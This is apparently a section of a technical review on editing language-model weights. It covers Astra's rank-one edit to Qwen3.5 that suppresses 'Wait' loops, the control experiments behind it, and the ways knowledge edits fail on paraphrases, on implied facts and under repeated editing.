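Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the exercise with 16 separate searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B and the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Astra again made the edits, with 50 requests per search. Three of the searches aimed to improve the smaller model's maths, and in all three Astra wrote in a direction built from rows of the unembedding matrix. The other 13 edits rescaled or deleted existing parts, or used directions from activations.

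Most of the readouts covered so far start with a vector and return words. Astra instead started with words and built a vector that would change their scores. It may have done this partly because its instructions were never to print raw lists of vocabulary tokens, in case offensive ones set off a content filter. It was also not allowed to edit the unembedding matrix or the final normalization.

The main edit contrasts words that reopen a question with words that move an argument forward:

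- Doubt words: Wait, However, But, Maybe, Perhaps
- Progress words: Therefore, Thus, So, Now, The, First, Next, Let

For each word, let r be its row of the unembedding matrix, multiplied coordinate by coordinate by the weights of the final normalization. If a word has several tokens, Astra used the first. The edit is then

D = average r of the doubt words − average r of the progress words

u = D / |D|

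new column 507 = old column 507 − u

The edit subtracted u from column 507 of the output matrix of the MLP in layer 23. Whenever neuron 507 has activation a, the MLP now adds −au to its previous output. This rank-one edit changed 1,023 of the column's 1,024 stored values, and the remaining change was too small to survive rounding. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 8.35% to 37.80%.

Layer 23 is the last layer, which makes this edit much easier to analyse than one in the middle of the network. No later layer can erase its output, compensate for it or copy it to another token. The direct effect is therefore the total effect on the next token's logits. If s is the final normalization's divisor, and the edit changes s very little, the average logit of the doubt words falls relative to that of the progress words by

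a|D| / s

No other vector of the same length would change this gap more. The edit acts just before the model applies the unembedding matrix, so drift between layers isn't a problem either.

The invented model from the earlier sections illustrates the effect, with Paris as the doubt word and Rome as the progress word. With the normalization weights (0.6, 6, 3), their r vectors are (0.6, 6, 0) and (1.2, 0, 0), so D is (−0.6, 6, 0) and its length is about 6. The state (5, 1, 1) gives Paris a logit of 3 and Rome a logit of 2. If the trigger neuron has activation 0.5, the edit lowers the gap between their logits by 0.5 × 6 / 3 = 1, and the two words tie at about 2. The logit of "bread" stays at 1.

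The formula guarantees only the average change, so "However" could fall less than the average, or even rise, as long as the other doubt words made up for it. The list also contains only forms without a leading space, which the model uses at the start of a line, so the edit lowers " but" in the middle of a sentence only to the extent that its row resembles those of the listed forms.

### The controls

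Astra ran several comparisons on 48 practice problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Change | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract u from column 507 | 20 |
| Remove column 507 | 4 |
| Add u to column 507 at half strength | 0 |
| Use a random direction of the same length, perpendicular to u | 10 |
| Remove ten "reconsideration-writing" neurons | 9 |
| Remove 24 neurons sensitive to repetition | 10 |
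| Redirect column 40 of layer 23 | 1 |

Removing neuron 507's column lowered the score slightly, which suggests that the neuron did not cause the loops. It was probably useful for editing because its activation seems to be positive at many of the points where the model would otherwise write "Wait". A push against "Wait" attached to the neuron therefore acts at those points. The bad result from adding u fits this explanation, since the neuron then encourages doubt words at the same points.

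Neuron 507 may instead be active almost everywhere, so that its timing doesn't matter and the edit works as a constant penalty on doubt words. Recording the neuron's activation inside and outside loops would help distinguish the two explanations, as would replacing that activation with its average.

The obvious readout-based edit is to find the columns that promote "Wait" and delete them. Deleting the ten "reconsideration-writing" neurons comes closest to this. With them deleted, the model solved three more problems than it did unedited, which could easily be chance on a sample of 48. One likely reason for the small gain is that many other neurons also promote these words. The successful edit didn't require finding them, because it added a push against whatever the rest of the model was writing. Geva and colleagues' polite columns in GPT-2 worked similarly.

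Redirecting column 40, which is in the same matrix as column 507, left only one correct answer. So success depends on which neuron writes the direction as well as on the direction itself, and the unembedding matrix contains no information about what activates the neuron.

The random direction is a weak control. If the runs were independent, the difference between 20 and 10 correct answers would be a little over two standard errors. More importantly, testing one random direction can't show how much results vary between random directions. A random vector in 1,024 dimensions also has little effect on any particular small group of words, so this control was easy to beat. A stricter test would build several directions from other sets of common words and subtract each from column 507 at the same length. That would show whether the contrast between doubt and progress matters, or whether disturbing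 any frequent words is enough to break the loop.

Astra also tested whether the edit works only by making the model more likely to stop thinking. Astra removed the part of u that affects the end-of-reasoning marker. With the full limit of 32,768 tokens, the model with this modified edit solved 25 of 48 problems, compared with 28 for the original edit and 7 for the unedited model. Directly making the marker more likely therefore isn't the main cause of the gain.

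At the same limit, Astra compared several strengths:

| Multiple of u subtracted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 48 | 7 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 21 | 18 |

The rise and fall look like a real effect of strength, but the peak at exactly 1 is uncertain because neighbouring scores differ by only a few problems.

Far more data supports the claim that the edit works at all. On six further sets of practice problems, 1,152 in total, correct answers rose from 126 to 484. The edit fixed 377 wrong answers and broke 19 right ones. But these sets compared only the edited and unedited models, so the evidence that this direction and this neuron matter still comes from the batches of 48.

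### Three searches, three edits

Hu and colleagues ran the maths search three times. All three edits changed the output matrix of the same MLP, and all three were rank-one edits that lowered "Wait". They differed in almost everything else:

| Search | What triggers the push | What it pushes against | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Neuron 507 | Doubt words relative to progress words | 1,023 | +29.45 |
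| First rerun | Activations late in a loop, minus those in its first cycle | "Wait" in several spellings | 1,037,572 | +5.00 |
| Second rerun | Activations just before a late "Wait", minus those before the first "Wait" | "Wait" | 1,981,083 | +27.30 |

Both triggers in the reruns are patterns over all 3,584 neurons of the MLP, instead of a single neuron, and come from the model's activations during loops. Astra removed everything these patterns shared with the average activations from the early part of a loop and from productive reasoning. Astra wanted the edit to leave a first, possibly useful "Wait" alone and to act only once the model had started to repeat itself.

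In both reruns, Astra also protected certain tokens, including digits and the marker that closes the reasoning, by removing from u any part that lay along their r vectors. In the first rerun, it also protected arithmetic signs and words such as "Therefore" and "Yes". Because the MLP is in the last layer, if u is perpendicular to a token's r vector, adding any amount of u leaves that token's logit unchanged, apart from the small change in s. The token's probability can still rise because the probability of "Wait" falls.

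The second rerun also set its strength in units that a reader can interpret. Its edit is

new W = W + κuvᵀ

where u points away from "Wait". Astra scaled v so that v · a averages 1 just before a late "Wait", where a is now the whole list of activations. It set κ to the typical divisor of the final normalization late in a loop, divided by |u · r(Wait)|. With those choices, κ|u · r(Wait)|/s is about 1, so the edit lowers the logit of "Wait" by about 1 on average at the moments it targets. This makes "Wait" about 2.7 times less likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

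The model was already running with a presence penalty of 1.5, a decoding setting that lowers the logit of every token that has appeared in the answer. Late in a long answer, it lowers the logits of "Therefore" and "Wait" equally, which may be why it didn't stop the loops.

The second rerun used only "Wait" and changed almost 2,000 times as many values as the main edit, yet it gained nearly as much. The three results therefore don't show that smaller edits work better, or that the doubt-and-progress contrast is the best direction. The number of changed values mainly reflects how many neurons the trigger covers, not how strong the edit is.

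The weak result of the first rerun has several possible causes:

- Its strength was 0.1 with a trigger of length 1, while the second rerun scaled its trigger to the activations. Without knowing how large v · a is during a loop, nobody can tell whether the first rerun's push was weaker.
- Its trigger came from three looping texts, and its list of protected tokens was longer.
- Much of it was lost to rounding. The model stores weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and about 72% of the values in the matrix stayed the same because the planned changes were too small.

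The instructions differed too. The first rerun began with the goal of fixing loops, and Hu and colleagues broadened that goal only after 46 requests. So the three runs show that different edits based on "Wait" can reduce looping, and that a reasonable-looking edit can achieve little, but they can't show which difference between the runs caused the different results.

### Effects on other benchmarks

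Hu and colleagues also tested the main maths edit on benchmarks it wasn't made for. The last column gives the score of a separate edit that Astra made for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Unedited | Maths edit | Edit made for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 25.25% | 28.28% | 29.67% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 21.40% | 33.58% | 58.12% |
| SciBench (university science problems) | 1.38% | 21.48% | 18.49% |
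| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On SciBench, the maths edit did slightly better than the edit Astra made for that benchmark, and the edit made for instruction following raised the MATH-500 score to 21.40%. These results suggest that the edits fix a problem the tasks have in common, most likely the failure to finish. With the main maths edit and thinking on, Qwen scored 37.80% on MATH-500, below the 41.0% that Syed measured for the unedited model with thinking off, although the two tests used different decoding settings.

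There was little to gain where loops weren't the main problem. Qwen3.5-9B already solves 97.70% of MATH-500. Astra's best maths edit for it raised accuracy on a practice batch by 29.69 points but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.35 points, so Astra kept the original weights. It did the same in six of the 16 searches, because gains on the first practice problems didn't hold up well enough to justify an edit.

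The edit may suppress useful doubt, and the gains on other benchmarks don't rule this out. A model sometimes has to write "Wait" to correct a real mistake, but the edit lowers that word's score in proportion to one neuron's activation, whether or not there is a mistake. Astra compared the edit's effect on repeated doubts with its effect on useful reasoning and judged the selectivity imperfect. The edit broke 19 answers on practice problems, which gives a rough measure of the damage in maths but not in tasks where changing one's mind matters more.

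### Choosing the trigger with a linear program

Barry argues that most of Astra's first search amounted to solving a standard optimization problem by hand. Finding the direction u took 15 minutes, but deciding which columns should write it, and how strongly, took about eight hours and 28 requests.

Written as a rank-one edit, the change adds (v · a)u to the residual stream at every token, where v has one number per column. Barry wanted a v that pushes hard against u inside a loop and hardly at all elsewhere. Since v · a is linear in v, both demands become linear inequalities:

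minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + …

with v · a ≤ −δ at looping tokens, and |v · a| ≤ ε at productive tokens

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push and ε is the largest tolerable disturbance. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the solution determines both which columns to use and their strengths. No v satisfied every inequality, so Barry allowed some violations but penalized them. Barry then kept the eight most influential columns in each layer and solved the problem again using only those.

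| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with an automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's direction, the program matched the original edit while changing an eighth as many weights, and each solution took about a minute. For the last row, Barry built the direction without a language model's help. A simple repetition detector labelled tokens in Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, and Barry took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

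This method is useful for edits based on readouts because it handles the trigger separately. A word readout can supply u, and a set of labelled activations can then supply v. Hu and colleagues found neuron 507, the trigger for their main edit, by trial and error. Applying the linear program to layer 23 with the doubt-and-progress direction would test whether a better trigger exists. It would also build into the weights an explicit limit on how much the edit may disturb productive text, at least on the texts used to fit it.

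### Weight editing or activation steering?

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, dispute the claim that Astra edits weights "natively". They describe its edit as context-dependent activation steering that pushes the hidden state along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. In their view, Astra behaved like a clever researcher who combined known steering methods with synthetic data.

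Describing the edit as steering is mathematically correct, because every rank-one edit, including ROME and all three of Hu and colleagues' maths edits, adds a fixed direction in an amount set by the activations. The dispute is therefore mostly about what Astra understood. Still, treating the edit as steering suggested improvements. Wang and colleagues kept the direction and trained the vector that sets the strength, which made the edit more effective. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry's automatic direction, which came from real answers, also did slightly worse on maths.

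Hu and colleagues' edits act even closer to the output than ordinary steering does. Because the edits are in the last layer, one could get the same effect without changing the weights by adjusting the logits at each step according to the MLP's activations. A fixed penalty on "Wait" that ignores the activations would be simpler. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, and it is the most informative missing baseline because, if it worked as well, the choice of neuron would hardly matter.

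The claim that Astra reads weights directly also needs care. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that in the original work Astra read raw numbers without tools only for networks of up to 172,000 weights. To edit Qwen, it used Python and ran the model on batches of practice problems. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, the full weights of small image classifiers as text. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but often guessed the meaning of the outputs from well-known datasets. Ahmed didn't test editing, but warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. Hu and colleagues' main search fits that warning, since Astra tried seven other interventions, several of them useless or harmful, before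 it tried column 507.

Syed supplies the comparison with ordinary training that the earlier work lacked. Using Qwen's own correct answers, Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients and tested the results with a limit of 4,096 tokens:

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The unedited model scored 15.4% under these conditions. The positions of the changed weights mattered a great deal when only a few were changed, but random positions worked almost as well when the edit changed about as many weights as Astra's first edit. The small share of weights changed in that first edit is therefore no evidence that Astra found special positions.

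The trained edits also work differently. The smaller one concentrated on four channels in layers 0 to 2 whose activations hardly vary. Qwen's linear layers have no bias terms, but changing the column of a nearly constant channel has almost the same effect as adding a fixed vector. When Syed trained only those four columns and then added three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead, accuracy on 96 problems was about the same. Fixed vectors can therefore stop many of the loops, even though they don't depend on whether the model is looping.

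Such a push tends to make the model finish early. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's first edit scored 52.1% and Syed's 1,398-weight edit 45.7%, but Syed's did much better at 4,096. Adding the larger trained edit to a half-strength version of Astra's raised the score from 46.7% to 62.2%. The two edits evidently correct different parts of the problem, even though both appear to fix the same loops.

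## How edits behave on inputs they were not tested on

The main maths edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B subtracted a vector u from one column of an MLP's output matrix. Such an edit acts wherever the neuron is active, whether or not the model is looping. If aⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j on input x, the layer's output changes by

−aⱼ(x) u

The word readout of this edit depends only on u, not on aⱼ(x), so it can't show where the edit will act or how strongly.

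One simple measure of the disturbance is the squared length of the change, averaged over a body of text:

average squared change = |u|² × average of aⱼ(x)²

Suppose u has length 1, and the neuron's activation is 2 on the 5% of tokens an editor wants to affect and 0.5 on the other 95%. The targeted tokens contribute 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 to the mean squared change, and the others contribute 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375. About 54% of the squared change therefore falls on tokens the editor meant to leave alone, even though the neuron is four times as active on the targeted ones. If the activation on the other tokens were 0.1, their share would be about 5%, with the same u and the same word list.

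A squared change in a logit doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. If the edit lowers a word's logit by 4 at activation 2, it lowers it by about 1 at activation 0.5, which changes the top prediction only where the word was leading by less than 1. Where the activation is negative, the edit raises the word's logit instead of lowering it as intended.

For a general rank-one edit uvᵀ, the average squared change in the output is |u|² vᵀCv, where C is the average of aaᵀ over input activations a. ROME uses C to limit this change. Estimating C to predict side effects requires activations from a large sample of text, and the prediction holds only for text like that sample.

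An edit's effect on other inputs can depend greatly on what triggers it. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares two scripted edits meant to make Qwen2.5-0.5B do simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, without the examples it normally needs in its prompt. Both edits add the average shift that such examples cause in the hidden state. The first adds it through a neuron with new input weights that make it respond to the task's prompt format, and the second through a neuron whose activation hardly varies. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 17.3 with the first edit and rose to 47.1 with the second. Accuracy on other tasks, with examples in the prompt, fell by 0.4 and 25.6 points, respectively.

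*EngramEdit* (2026) limits side effects in a similar way, by editing embeddings for short word sequences. The method penalizes large changes to entries that many texts use. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

### New wordings of the same task

Skianis and Likas mainly studied edits that language models built by hand, without gradients, from 16 examples and at most 50 runs of the edited model. The editors had the exact format of the test, a line with "Input:" followed by one with "Output:", and most of their edits worked only in that format. In a repeat of the experiment, the only editor was GPT-6 Astra, and it was told that the score would be an average over four wordings.

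| Wording of the test | Edits by Astra, told of one wording | Edits by Astra, told of four | Unedited model with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input/Output | 92.6% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| Question and answer | 12.8% | 84.7% | 88.6% |
| An arrow after the word | 4.7% | 59.0% | 86.0% |
| Word/answer | 19.0% | 84.3% | 87.7% |
| Five wordings no editor knew of | 4.9–7.3% (range over all editors) | 20.9% | 79.9% |

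The edits worked on the wordings available to Astra but rarely on others. Ordinary training with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, had the same weakness and reached only 29.8% on the five new wordings. When the edits had to cover four wordings, the median number of changed values rose from about 546,000 to 8.7 million, and average perplexity rose from 17.5 to 19.9.

Only the larger edits raised perplexity by more than 5%. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 values did so, compared with 4 of the 41 that changed between 100,000 and 10 million, and 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million. But size is only a rough guide, since one edit changed 118 million values of Mistral-7B without changing perplexity.

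Perplexity on Wikipedia text also doesn't show how an edit affects the inputs most at risk. Across 23 edits that added a working trigger neuron, the neuron's median activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the five other tasks in the same format, and 0.00 on ordinary text. The neuron responded much more to the format than to the task. Edits by Gemini 4 Argon lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 points, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 values.

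### Contexts that bring back the old answer

An edit can also fail when only the text before the question changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, an edited Llama-3-8B correctly names the new president of the United States, but answers "Joe Biden" again if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president. They tried three kinds of opening: a question like this one, a repetition of the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary of the old answer.

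ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all scored 100% without the Wikipedia summary. With it, the old answer came back in 55% of ROME's edits, 53% of MEMIT's and 73% of AlphaEdit's. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the test set contains only cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method had already reverted.

Xie and colleagues looked for the cause by patching hidden states from a run with the misleading opening into a run without it. Patching in early-layer states at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. Patching in later-layer states at the prompt's last token made the old answer more likely than the new one.

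Xie and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for the components that raised the old answer's probability. At the last token, some late attention blocks raised it, while the MLPs lowered it. They zeroed every head whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36%, but the new answer's rose only from 16% to 21%.

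The heads found with the readout therefore contribute to the failure, but the old answer still ranked first when they were zeroed. Zeroing an equal number of other heads would show how much of the drop was specific to these. ROME and MEMIT edit only MLPs, so these heads could still promote the old answer after the edits.

### Facts that follow from an edit

If one fact changes, the facts that follow from it should change too. Two benchmarks have made this a common test. Zhong and colleagues introduced MQuAKE in 2023, with questions that chain two to four facts. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, checks a wider range of consequences. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates it with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

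| Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince founded it.) | The new sibling |
| Who is the sibling of Prince, under his full name? | The new sibling |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Park and Jo list two further tests in RippleEdits, one for logical consequences and one for related facts that the edit should not change. If the vector that an edit adds reads as the new sibling's name, that name fits the second and third questions but is the wrong answer to the other two.

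The order of the facts also matters. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested questions that combine a newly written fact with one the model had learned earlier, with the new fact coming first. Three models that had learned the new facts through fine-tuning answered only about 30% of these correctly. PMET, the shallow-layer method described earlier, instead failed mostly when the edited fact came second.

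These experiments used different models and questions, but the contrast has a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write the new answer, which helps most when that answer is the last step. PMET changes early layers, so it helps only if later layers still have a step to carry out. Testing the edited fact in only one position could make either method look much better than it is.

Scoring can also miss failures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) counts a MQuAKE question as correct if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edited model can pass this test even if it would generate a third answer.

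*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions. A model edited to say that someone's language is English shouldn't answer "English" when asked which language is not theirs. The results suggest that many edits succeed through a shortcut from the subject to the answer, regardless of the question. Edits that write a word's direction into the weights are especially prone to this, because they promote the word whenever the trigger is active. They could avoid the error only if the trigger responded to the negation.

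### Scores when the model writes freely

Most success rates for fact editing come from lenient scoring. The researcher feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time, checks whether it predicts each next token, and stops at the end of the correct answer. The model gets partial credit, and an early mistake can't affect later tokens. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used edits to correct wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions and let the edited models write freely. On Llama-2-7B, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

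They changed the scoring one part at a time on Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| The usual method | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Another language model judges whether the answer is right | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| The model writes until it stops by itself | 47.8% | 46.1% |
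| The prompt includes instructions for the task | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Most of the loss came from what the models wrote after the right answer, which was often repetitive, irrelevant or false. Unedited models can also keep writing past the answer when the prompt has no instructions, so the edits may not have caused all of the loss. A word readout does not reveal this problem because it shows which tokens a vector promotes, not what the model will write several tokens later.

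Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the usual tests for side effects miss many changes in a model's output. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT. On facts that should have stayed the same, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer 87.7% of the time, down from 89.3% before the edits. But its most likely next token matched the unedited model's on 76.8% of the prompts, and on 46.0% in a second dataset. Some of these changes are harmless, such as a different way to begin the same answer.

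Changing the strength of MEMIT's protection for existing outputs by a factor of 10,000 moved the usual score by 2.6 points and agreement with the unedited model by 21 points. The usual score can therefore make an edit with weak protection look almost as safe as one with strong protection.

### Damage from repeated edits

The side effects of single edits add up. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another, models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the right answer at most 0.2% of the time. MEMIT did much better when they made all the corrections in one batch.

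Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the difference to growth in the edited weights. Standard MEMIT ignores earlier edits when it computes a new one, so the total change can grow in proportion to their number. AlphaEdit also protects the activation patterns of facts it has already edited, which reduces the worst case to logarithmic growth. Their own update gives the same result as one large batch:

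new W = W + λ(r − Da)aᵀA⁻¹

Here a is the new fact's activation pattern, r is the output change it needs relative to the original model, and D is the sum of all earlier edits. A combines the patterns of ordinary text with those of every fact edited so far, and λ sets the weight given to new facts. Subtracting Da accounts for what earlier edits already add at this pattern. With this correction, the total change stays below a fixed limit as long as the patterns and required changes don't grow. The equivalence is exact for a single layer but only approximate when edits to one layer alter the inputs of the next.

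On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 single edits. With the corrected version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer 91.3% of the time after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But the edits worked on only 49.0% of paraphrases, so preventing the model's collapse didn't make the edits generalize reliably to new wording.

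Other 2026 results on AlphaEdit vary. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After 100 edits with ROME, its accuracy on maths problems was close to zero, while AlphaEdit barely changed it. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that AlphaEdit preserves general abilities for longer than other methods but eventually destroys them too.

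The reasoning model could also start with the new answer and then return to the old one as it reasoned, a failure that next-token tests miss. A system that looked up new facts in an external store without changing the weights answered 90% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit.

Ren and colleagues suggest that edits do harm along directions in which hidden states normally vary little. They divide the change along each direction by the state's typical size along it, so even a small change can be relatively large where the typical size is small. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the largest relative changes in one late layer were along such directions, partly because of this division. They also caution that a large relative change may not alter behaviour.

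Edits can also damage abilities that the usual tests leave out. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) used LoRA to make 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%, although perplexity tripled. Anand then asked it about facts that the edits hadn't touched and supplied documents, some of them outdated or misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after the LoRA edits, and to 45.4% after 1,000 edits with MEMIT.

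Random changes help separate this from general damage. Anand used an error score that rises as the model's confidence gets worse at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones. LoRA raised this score by 0.107, while random noise of the same size in the same layers raised it by 0.005. Even noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37% raised it by only 0.088.

MEMIT spread its changes over five layers. No single layer's change had much effect, so an editor who tested the layers one at a time would have missed the combined effect. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, MMLU accuracy fell to chance while the edits still succeeded 100% of the time.

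### Why a clean readout doesn't confirm an edit

If an edit removed the old word's direction, the word is nearly guaranteed to disappear from the readout, so running the lens again provides little evidence of whether the model still uses the fact.

Suppose an edit removes the logit-lens direction d from a hidden state h. Let e be the direction through which later layers use the word, also of length 1. The state's component along e changes from e · h to

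e · h − (e · d)(d · h)

If d and e are nearly perpendicular, the second term is small and later layers receive almost the same signal as before. In an early layer of Gemma-3-4B, the average cosine between the logit-lens and Jacobian-lens directions is 0.06. If e · d has that value and d · h = 1, the component along e changes by only 0.06. The word would no longer show up in the logit-lens readout, but later layers might still use it.

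Conversely, a model can stop giving an answer that can still be decoded from its middle layers. Xie and colleagues found a related effect in a version of Llama-3.2-3B that was supposed to have forgotten certain facts. Some attention heads still wrote the old answers when a prompt brought them back. Removing the most relevant tenth of the directions these heads write lowered the old answer's probability from 54% to 29%.

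A readout taken at the edited location can also look right when the model answers wrongly. In the experiments on superficial editing, the model still gave the old answer on some prompts. Even on those prompts, the new answer ranked above the old one at the subject's last token in early layers, and the failure arose in later layers at a different token.

Finding the intended vector in the edited weights is also not enough to show that it causes the edit's effect. Skianis and Likas split 47 edits into the part that matched the editors' usual construction and everything else. The matching part alone kept at least 90% of the edit's accuracy in 37 cases. In five others, the remaining changes produced the effect, even though the expected neuron was present.

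### Tests that would expose these failures

An editor can catch most of these failures by testing the edited and unedited models on the same inputs, none of which were used to choose the edit.

| Test | What to compare | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | New wordings, misleading openings and negated questions, with free generation | The edit depends on one format or links the subject to a word regardless of the question |
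| Implied facts | Chains with the edited fact first and last, other names for the subject, and related facts that should stay the same | The new answer is available only as text to repeat, or at only one stage of the computation |
| Unrelated tasks | Ordinary text, other tasks in the same format, and tasks that use supplied documents | The neuron is also active elsewhere, or general abilities have declined |
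| Equal-norm random edits | Several random directions of the same length in the same column | Any disturbance of that column would have worked |
| Randomly chosen columns | The same direction in several other columns | The choice of neuron made no difference |
| Several strengths | Success and side effects at each strength | The edit works only at a strength that does too much harm |

The number of random edits matters because an edit that is no better than random will beat all of 19 random edits one time in 20 by chance, and will beat a single random edit half the time. Skianis and Likas added random noise to the weights their editors had changed, matching the size of the edits. The noise hardly reproduced the shift in hidden states that examples cause, so the values the editors wrote mattered. But this control can't show whether editing other columns would have worked as well.

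The size of an edit also matters when moving it to another column, because two edits of equal length can change the layer's output by very different amounts. In the opening example, the root mean square of the neuron's activation is about 0.66. For a neuron whose root mean square is 0.1, u would have to be 6.6 times as long to produce the same average squared change. A fair comparison should include both an edit of equal length and one scaled to produce an equal change. Otherwise, a randomly chosen neuron may seem useless only because it is rarely active.

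As another control, Anand repeated the whole procedure with the targets shuffled between facts. After 100 edits with an aggressive LoRA setting, the shuffled version reproduced the entire loss of discrimination between documents, so Anand attributed that loss to the training itself and dropped the setting from the main results.

Doubling u doubles the push on the targeted tokens but quadruples the average squared change, so an edit that looks better than another at full strength may only be stronger. A fair test would try several strengths, find those at which both edits do the same damage on unrelated tasks, and compare their success there.
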